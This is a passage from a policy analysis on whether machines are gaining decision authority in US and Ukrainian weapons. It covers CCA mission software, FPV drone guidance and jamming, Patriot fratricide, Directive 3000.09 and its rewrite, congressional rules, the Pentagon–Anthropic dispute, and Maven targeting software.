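The Air Force buys a CCA's mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft, an approach it calls "software sold separately". This software carries out the combat tasks, while different software keeps the jet in the air. FlightGlobal (2026) reported in February that the mission software would at first handle the use of air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, including taking tasks from their pilots and sending back sensor data. Given the July rule, using weapons here means running the attack after a person has ordered it.

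Six companies hold six-year contracts to supply this software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins also won funding for a six-month contest. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the three for another six months and pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase, said on 28 September that the next cut was getting close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

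Even the winner's position will be insecure. The Air Force can order licences from any of the six at any time, and it plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to switch, as Helfrich explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. It will pay the full licence fee only if the people who fly with the software find it useful.

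An open interface makes the switching possible. Every supplier's software has to comply with a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, and a program that complies should run on either jet. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) describes tests in which Collins's software flew on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI's on the Anduril jet. Both software companies told FlightGlobal that their programs would also work on the other aircraft. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*, one of the company's older drones, the MQ-20 Avenger, switched in mid-flight from General Atomics' autonomy software to Shield AI's in 2025. No independent source seems to have confirmed how smoothly the switch went.

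With this arrangement, the Air Force could give every CCA it owns more capable software, or simpler software after an accident, without buying another airframe. Neither update would change the rule on who releases weapons.

### Delays and a crash

In one of the programme's setbacks, a General Atomics prototype crashed in April 2026 shortly after take-off from a company airport in California. The company said the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and it corrected the software. Flights stopped for roughly a month according to DefenseScoop, or about six weeks according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The fault was in the software that keeps the jet flying and had no bearing on how well a machine can pick targets. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the decision to award the contract.

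The mission software seems to have slipped behind the airframes. In February Helfrich said the Air Force would decide "by the end of the year", and FlightGlobal reported that the decision would cover both the aircraft and the mission software. The Air Force awarded the airframe contracts early, in June, but the choice of a primary software supplier had moved to summer 2027, about six months later than FlightGlobal's report implied. The Air Force may have split one decision into two, since it did fund three software suppliers in June. Either way, it committed to building the jets before it had chosen the primary supplier of their mission software.

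A long wait for funding would threaten the 2030 goal sooner than a lack of factory space would. The first production lot has to wait for the 2027 defence budget, in which the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying. Congress had not passed that budget by late November. A stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* expected legislators to write another. General Atomics was meanwhile building jets at its own financial risk, as Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* reported in September. The company says it can deliver up to six a month, and at that rate its factory alone would need about two years to build 150.

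If the wait makes the Air Force miss its goal, then under the sceptical argument that would be evidence that machines are gaining authority slowly. By the same reasoning, the early contracts of June 2026 should have been evidence that machines were gaining authority fast, but a month later the Air Force announced that a human would decide every weapon release. Procurement timing is weak evidence about authority if it counts only when purchases are late.

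A more reasonable argument treats spending as a sign of commitment to autonomy. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* took the large increase in CCA funding in 2024 as a "definitive answer" to doubts about whether an Air Force led by pilots was serious about autonomy. Funding does reveal something about intentions, because no air force spends billions on uncrewed jets it doesn't expect to use, but it reveals much less about which decisions those jets will make. In its briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service separated the question of how many CCAs to buy from the risks and benefits of relying more heavily on autonomy.

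### Ukraine: millions of drones and a pilot for nearly every one

Ukraine has bought drones in the large numbers that Replicator lacked. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Each carries a camera and an explosive charge, and a pilot steers it using goggles that show the camera's picture.

Almost all of these drones had a pilot for the whole flight, at least at first. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent of roughly 2 million drones. The share has probably risen since. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year. Those kits would equip only about 0.7 per cent of 4.5 million FPV drones, although kits made by Ukrainian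 companies would raise the figure. Ukraine does not appear to publish a full count, so the current share is uncertain, but people were still steering nearly all of the millions of drones its army had bought.

With automatic guidance for the last stage of an attack, the pilot usually flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it from several hundred metres away. The software stores what the marked patch of the image looks like, searches for it in each new camera frame, and adjusts the motors to keep it in the centre of the picture as the drone closes in. It needs no further instructions, so the drone carries on even if the pilot loses the video feed. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle nearby may make the software lose the target or lock onto the wrong thing.

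In this procedure, the pilot still picks the target, and the software steers for a few seconds. This gives the software real authority, because the pilot may no longer be able to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up, but much less than letting a drone find and attack targets on its own. The "Terminator mode" reported near Chasiv Yar would give the software more authority, but that report is unconfirmed.

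### Why jamming decides who steers

A pilot's control signal gets weaker as the drone flies away, and a jammer's signal gets stronger as the drone comes near it. In open air both follow the same rule: the power received falls with the square of the distance. For a pilot and a jammer that transmit equally strongly, the jammer's advantage at the drone is

(distance from pilot ÷ distance from jammer)²

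Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer. When the drone is 2 kilometres from the tank, it is 8 kilometres from the pilot, and the jammer's signal is (8 ÷ 2)² = 16 times as strong as the pilot's. At 200 metres it is (9.8 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 2,400 times as strong. The real figures depend on antennas, frequencies and power, and a good radio can tolerate some interference, but the link is still most likely to fail during the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most. A diving drone also often drops behind hills or buildings, out of the radio's line of sight.

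A brigade with 50 drones faces the same jammer as a brigade with 50,000, and has the same reason to let software control the last few seconds of flight. A sceptic could plausibly reply that a large stock lets a brigade tolerate losses and keep its pilots in charge. But then brigades with more drones would give them less authority, whereas the argument from shortfalls depends on numbers and authority rising together.

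Jamming does not force armies to use autonomy, either. Both armies fly drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands without a radio signal that could be jammed. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but the pilot stays in control until impact. Ukraine has responded to jamming with software on some drones and fibre on others, so although jamming best explains why control has been handed to software, it does not determine how far that handover will go.

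Hit rates show why armies want the software. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak soldier who served with a drone team in Ukraine, found that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit, or 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions the team called off before launch. Bondar put the usual success rate at 10 to 20 per cent and wrote that automatic guidance raised it to about 70 to 80 per cent.

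These figures have different denominators and come from different stretches of the front. None comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The developers of guidance kits know the systems best, but they also have a commercial interest in them. The increase from roughly 15 to 75 per cent is therefore best treated as an upper estimate, though an improvement half that size would still be large.

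If Bondar is roughly right, the software also reduces how many drones an army needs: 1,000 hits take about 6,700 drones at a 15 per cent hit rate and about 1,300 at 75 per cent. An army short of drones would have more reason than an army with plenty to hand the final seconds to the software, so a procurement shortfall could even speed up delegation. That may not happen, since a shortage of drones often comes with a shortage of chips and money for the software, but the possibility makes even the direction of the supposed link uncertain.

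A shortage of people could also lead an army with more drones to give them more authority. Each piloted mission takes several people, so an army that wanted to fly ten times as many drones would need either ten times as many crews or drones that needed less supervision. This is the strongest form of the sceptic's premise, and it deserves some weight. In Ukraine, though, automatic guidance has so far mostly helped pilots without replacing them, since a person still flies the drone to the target and marks it. The argument also depends on the number of drones per operator, rather than the total number. A CCA pilot directing two uncrewed jets has the same workload whether the Air Force owns 150 of them or 1,000.

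### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Ships and air-defence batteries have had weapons that can fire by themselves for more than forty years, always in modest numbers. The US Navy began putting Phalanx guns on its ships in 1980. It has fewer than a hundred ships with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missile launchers. The US Army has about 15 battalions of Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles.

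All three can engage automatically because their crews may not have time to respond any other way. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away will arrive in under half a minute. Phalanx works at very short range, so it may have only two or three seconds to fire. Its radar finds the missile, and its computer checks the missile's speed and heading against settings the crew has chosen. The gun then fires while the radar tracks both the missile and the shells to correct the aim.

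The crew of an Aegis ship has more choices. Before a fight, the crew can write rules that describe a threat by features such as speed, altitude and direction. In one setting, the computer fires at anything that meets the rules unless someone intervenes. In others, a person must approve each launch. A captain may therefore allow automatic fire in the morning, when an attack looks likely, and switch it off in the afternoon, when airliners are overhead, while the number of launchers on the ship stays the same.

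Patriot is a case in which a system's authority went down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery fired on a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly was not working. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 policy, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a person approved the launch, relying on the computer's mistaken classification.

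In Scharre's account, Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a battery's screen showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as a launcher was available. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

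The standby order had reduced the machine's authority on paper, but one routine command unintentionally restored it. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, concluded that crews operated Patriot in a largely automatic way and had been trained to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training, but not fewer launchers. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries in the theatre, and the same equipment could have more or less authority depending on a switch, an order and its crew's training.

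The number of batteries did affect the risk of accidents. With so many of them watching tens of thousands of friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once. At the same error rate, a large stock of automatic weapons produces more accidents than a small one, and accidents make commanders take authority back, so here too an increase in the number of systems can reduce the authority given to them.

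### Where the cases fall

If numbers and authority rose together, the cases in the table below would mostly have either few systems with low authority or many systems with high authority. Only the uncrewed jets fit this pattern.

| | Low authority: a person chooses each target | High authority: the machine may engage without approval for each shot |
|---|---|---|
| **Few systems** | CCA prototypes. Software flies the jet and runs the firing sequence, but a person orders each attack. | Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes, with a crew that can intervene. |
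| **Many systems** | Ukraine's FPV drones. Most have a pilot throughout, and some steer themselves for the last few seconds. | No clear case. Land mines would qualify if a pressure plate could be said to decide anything, but Directive 3000.09 excludes them. |

Nobody has yet fielded attack drones in the hundreds of thousands with permission to choose their own targets, which supports the sceptic's view that such weapons are arriving slowly. But this fact doesn't justify using delivery figures to measure autonomy, because Ukraine fielded drones in large numbers without giving them more authority to choose targets.

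A sceptic can also object that the systems in the top right corner, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, are defensive, and that defence is a special case. Their targets are mostly missiles, which fly fast, look distinctive on radar and carry nobody. The weapons protect a ship or a base whose crew is close enough to intervene, and waiting for a person may mean losing the ship. None of this is true of a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town, so the sceptic concludes that forty years of automatic defence are poor evidence that armies will soon allow automatic attack.

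This is largely right as a point about forecasting. A navy that trusts Phalanx to shoot down an incoming missile has not shown that it would trust a drone to attack a truck. The Patriot deaths weaken this contrast, since both aircraft had people in them and the computer classified the Tornado as a missile, but picking out a target from a radar track at sea is still different from picking one out on a crowded road.

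This reply works less well as a defence of the argument from shortfalls. Every feature that makes these weapons special concerns the task, not the size of the stock: how fast the threat moves, how easily a sensor can recognise it, who is nearby, and how much harm a delay would do. A sceptic who makes this reply is no longer claiming that authority depends on numbers, but that it depends on the task. That is probably true, but delivery figures cannot test it. Among weapons that attack, Ukraine's millions of drones and the Air Force's few prototype jets both have little authority to choose targets. The sceptic's conclusion is consistent with that comparison, but the missed deliveries don't support it.

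The special case may also be growing. The CCAs' first job is air combat, where speeds are high, civilians are fewer than on the ground and jamming may cut the link to the pilot. Some of the reasons for letting Phalanx fire by itself therefore apply to them, though less strongly. Cheap attack drones are also arriving in groups too large for a gun crew on land to deal with one drone at a time, which puts the crew in much the same position as a ship under missile attack. The pressure on commanders to delegate there depends on how many drones the enemy can launch, which a shortfall in American deliveries does not reduce.

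## Who decides how much authority a weapon gets, and are those rules changing?

Four officials near the top of the Pentagon decide whether many new kinds of autonomous weapon may go ahead. They get that power from Directive 3000.09, a department policy, not a law. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so.

### How a weapon gets approved

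The full text, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Replicator's reconnaissance drones therefore fall outside it, however much they do for themselves. So, on a plain reading, does software that only recommends targets. A weapon that the Directive does cover goes through these steps:

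1. Engineers design the weapon so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more instructions.
2. The armed service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs a senior review, using a flow chart in the Directive.
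3. If it does, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, the stage after prototypes and early experiments. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. The service develops the weapon and tests it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
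5. Three officials must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment now takes the place of the research official.

At the early review, officials look mainly at the design and the plans. They ask whether the weapon will let people exercise judgment, how the service has accounted for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the service has to demonstrate that trained operators understand the weapon and can switch its functions off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

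Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though ordinary testing and legal checks still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which would include a Switchblade whose operator picks each target
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, provided they engage equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
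- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemptions for defensive weapons have widened. Breaking Defense reported in early 2023 that the new version added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the older exemption to defences whose supervisor is elsewhere on the network. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. An enemy tank also counts as equipment, although it usually has people inside.

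An approved weapon needs no new review unless someone changes it substantially, for example by giving it new algorithms or a new set of targets. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The Directive doesn't define that term, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to announce them. Even with a waiver, the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply.

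None of these steps depends on quantity. Officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use, so ten drones need the same reviews as ten thousand, and one approval covers any number built later. Delivery is also different from fielding, which the Directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use, excluding tests and exercises. An autonomous drone could therefore reach a unit for an exercise, and count towards a delivery target, before officials approved it for operational use.

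### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires an informed human decision before the use of force, according to Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the policy in 2023. He writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this decision can come well before the weapon finds its target, so a person does not have to approve each attack. Such approval is usually called having a human in the loop, a term he says the Directive intentionally omits.

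Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used where jamming has cut all communications. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software, and attacks what it finds. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts both human decisions as judgment over the use of force, and notes that existing radar-guided missiles work in much the same way with less sophisticated seekers.

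He then considers a harder case, in which a commander sends a second generation of the Air Force's uncrewed jets (CCAs) to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, and the jets fire at the bombers they identify. The Directive would allow this if the jets had passed their tests and the senior reviews, and the commander would be responsible for what they did. The Air Force's statement of July 2026, that only a human operator may decide to release a CCA's weapons, is therefore stricter than Pentagon policy. The Air Force could relax that rule without a change to the Directive.

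A current Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the policy differently, claiming that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the Directive's text. It may be true in the looser sense Horowitz allows, that some person always authorises the mission, but anyone who takes it to mean that a person approves each target will be misled.

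The standard is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Horowitz expects more autonomy on "clean" battlefields, where a ship or an aircraft is easy to identify, and much less for a tank that might meet anything. This makes sense as engineering, but it also allows a weapon's authority to grow a long way without a change in the wording. The phrase that covers Phalanx in its automatic mode would also cover a jet that hunts bombers.

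Policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using them.

### How often officials have used the review

The last public figure dates from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, which the Pentagon had created seven years earlier. In January 2023, officials told campaigners that they couldn't comment on specific weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

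The zero has more than one explanation. Perhaps no service had proposed a weapon that needed the review, so machines had gained little authority of this kind. Or a deputy secretary may have waived the review, giving machines some of that authority with less scrutiny than the policy intended. According to a July 2026 Just Security article, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known direct denial from the Pentagon. The absence of reports favours the first explanation, but the secrecy is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

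Horowitz suggests another reason services might not ask. Many people inside the Pentagon believed that the policy banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. He argues that these myths created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomy. Horowitz helped write the 2023 text, so he has some interest in blaming its readers. But if he is right, a misunderstanding was part of what held delegation back, and a clear memo could correct it without any new production.

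### The order to rewrite the Directive

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that.

The administration says the yearly reviews are needed because AI is changing quickly. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, similarly told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. The memorandum also aims more broadly to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Hegseth had argued more bluntly, in a January speech at SpaceX, that moving too slowly was a greater danger to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend.

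A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also worried about bases, because an allied government might withdraw permission for US forces to operate in its country if an American weapon killed civilians there. An enemy would therefore have a motive to trick a badly tested weapon into killing them. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm, and wanted answers by 26 June.

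His argument about bases is his best, because it doesn't depend on valuing caution over military strength. But he was objecting to a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen. He could cite the short deadline and the language about barriers, but not any safeguard officials had decided to drop. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about possible changes because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

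The new Directive does not appear to have been published as of early December, three months after the deadline. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported in late September that the Pentagon had not released it. The Pentagon may have finished it and kept it internal, though it cleared the 2023 version for public release. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules in force.

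IANS also reported that the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to remove safeguards from a proposed United Nations framework on autonomous weapons, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. This is only a modest hint of what the administration wants, because American resistance to such language is not new. Horowitz notes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control".

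A sceptic could cite the missed deadline as evidence that authority is spreading slowly. It is more relevant than a missed delivery because it concerns the rules, but it is still not strong evidence. The 2023 text already permits autonomous weapons, so a service that wants one can apply under the old rules while it waits for the new ones.

### What Congress might require

Congress could set limits that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself. Its vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the Directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Covered systems would have to

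- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an engagement
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- send operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets

The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to help target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. While proposing these limits, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems.

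These requirements could restrict more than the present policy does. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can recall after launch, seems to conflict with a rule that operators must be able to intervene, unless a court or the Pentagon read the rule as applying only while communications work. The bill's drafters may not have intended to forbid such a missile, but a requirement of this kind would give officials less discretion over the amount of human control.

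The House version would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon's judgment. Because Trump has already ordered an update, the House version would change less.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) of 17 November. No final text appears to have been released by the end of that month.

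If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. That would delay the Senate's autonomy rules but might not kill them, because Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, which took most of its text on autonomy from a bill he wrote with Chris Coons.

None of the disputes that held up the bill was about autonomous weapons. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" because the requested budget increase had tied them together. So the rules and the purchases share a timetable here. But the Senate's text is a set of limits, so if Congress delays it, a late budget could coincide with looser control over these weapons.

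### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can set limits as well. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused. It rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Among other things, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

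In a public statement in February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might become important for national defence. But he argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, and that a company shouldn't knowingly supply a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable.

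The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which he called illegal. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. The official who spoke to NOTUS later expressed the same principle, saying that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

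Both sides had a stronger case than their opponents tended to admit. Elected governments normally decide how their armies fight, and a commander has good reason to dislike software whose maker can rule out a mission. But the Directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" could include them even if the department doesn't currently want them. If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, the disputed clause would have restricted it little in the near term.

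The two sides mostly disagreed about who should judge reliability. The Pentagon already reviews it before fielding a weapon. Someone who trusts that review has little reason to want a second veto from the supplier, so it matters how well the review works in practice.

The dispute matters to the argument from shortfalls because Anthropic was already a supplier and the parties were arguing about permission. The Pentagon could have gained or lost the right to use the same model in an autonomous weapon without receiving any additional products.

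### How closely developers follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a study of the Pentagon's checks on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these ten projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

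The GAO asked about six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, among them testing and real-time monitoring. NPR's account, carried in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives these results:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 of 10 |
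| Officials who reported that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that helps teach the guidelines (February 2026) | 3 of 10 authorised |

Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for 300, and officials reported the answers themselves. Some of the numbers also look worse than they are, because a team that has identified risks may be doing its job better than one that has found none. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

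The answers on monitoring are more worrying. The Directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before a weapon that needs senior review can be fielded. If the three officials' projects include such a weapon, its developers will have to settle the monitoring question before it is fielded. Projects that are exempt, or that aren't weapons, may never have to meet that requirement.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon more clearly define the responsibilities of the office that oversees responsible AI and address understaffing. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October, and the GAO judged it unlikely to fill the vacant posts. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate bill would give that office more work on autonomous weapons. With too few staff, the Pentagon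 could either approve weapons more slowly or check them less carefully, and neither the survey nor the budget request shows which it would choose.

### Counter-drone equipment that waited for permission

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons deals with delays between delivery and use. He identified four kinds of approval that had held up equipment: permission to connect a system to military networks, permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. In an announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon promised to cut the time needed for approval to operate tested systems "from months to days or weeks".

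Lawyers must generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed. ExecutiveGov reported that where tests show the risk is low or manageable, officials must give interim approval so that troops can start using the equipment. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and if an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

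Hegseth thus made it more work to refuse than to approve. In the corrected version of 5 November, he also told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent. The other corrections she describes were minor and mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

The memo is good evidence that equipment can be ready before its use is approved, because the defence secretary would be unlikely to set deadlines if approvals weren't being delayed. It gives no figure for how many systems were waiting or for how long. It also isn't specifically about machine autonomy. Many counter-drone systems have a person at the controls, and a radio jammer needs permission to use a frequency whether a soldier or a computer switches it on.

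### Did the rules follow the deliveries?

The dates give little support to the idea that drone procurement changed the rules. Hicks signed the current Directive in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as saying that the timing came from a requirement to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. He later added that the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had made an update worthwhile. Replicator then delivered hundreds of drones, with thousands more on order, while the Directive stayed the same.

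The order to rewrite it came in June 2026, after Replicator had missed its target and before DAWG had received most of the money it wanted. If permission followed deliveries, that would have been an odd moment to loosen the rules. The reasons that officials gave were the speed of AI development and the wish to deploy it faster. (Some people think that shortfalls themselves push officials towards looser rules, but that is a different claim from the sceptic's.)

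The rules and the purchases are still somewhat related. The same administration that wants faster approvals also asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, so political will could drive both. The counter-drone memo also suggests that having equipment troops aren't allowed to use can lead a defence secretary to change the approvals. Even in that case, the more obvious pressure was the growing number of drones that Vincent reports had been intruding over American bases.

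The handful of rule changes in four years shows that officials can widen or narrow a weapon's permitted authority while deliveries are stalled, and can leave it unchanged while deliveries rise. So few changes can't rule out a weak connection between deliveries and permitted authority. Still, the text of the next Directive, or a count of senior reviews and waivers, would give better early warning of more autonomous weapons than the number of drones shipped.

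## Is decision authority moving upward through targeting and planning software?

If machines were gaining authority over whole campaigns, the change would probably appear in headquarters software before it appeared in weapons. Staff officers plan campaigns with maps, databases and lists, and a drone becomes involved only when someone gives it a target. The closest thing the US military has to a program that takes over some of these planning choices is the Maven Smart System, or Maven. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets, priorities or plans to people who formally decide.

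Units get such software through licences and updates, which require no manufacturing, so it never appears in a count of delivered weapons. On 1 October 2026 a new licence allowed every Marine Corps command, reserves included, to open Maven accounts. Until then only certain commands could use it, and only on one secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). When the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract in 2025, an Army official said in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) that this would shorten the wait for licences, though nobody had yet decided to buy any. The Pentagon does not seem to have promised a number of licences by a set date, so it had no public target to miss.

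A count of accounts has the same weakness as a count of drones, though. It shows how many people can open the program but not which decisions they leave to it.

### From sensor data to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon had far more drone video than analysts to watch it. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it left after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir took over. Two accounts, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, together describe roughly this sequence:

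1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Analysts can confirm or correct the label.
3. Commanders ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the system ranks them by strategic importance.
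4. For each target, the system proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. The system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, within minutes according to Klare.

Since late 2024, Anthropic's large language model Claude has helped with the lists and with questions typed in plain English. Press accounts summarised by The Decoder add that Maven bases its weapon recommendations partly on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

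The ranking in step 3 matters most for upward creep, because the order in which a military attacks thousands of targets makes up much of a campaign. According to Defense One (2026), a headquarters' planning directorate then turns the target database into a war plan, and its operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that fly. People write the plan and the orders, but if software helped fill and rank the database, it has influenced both.

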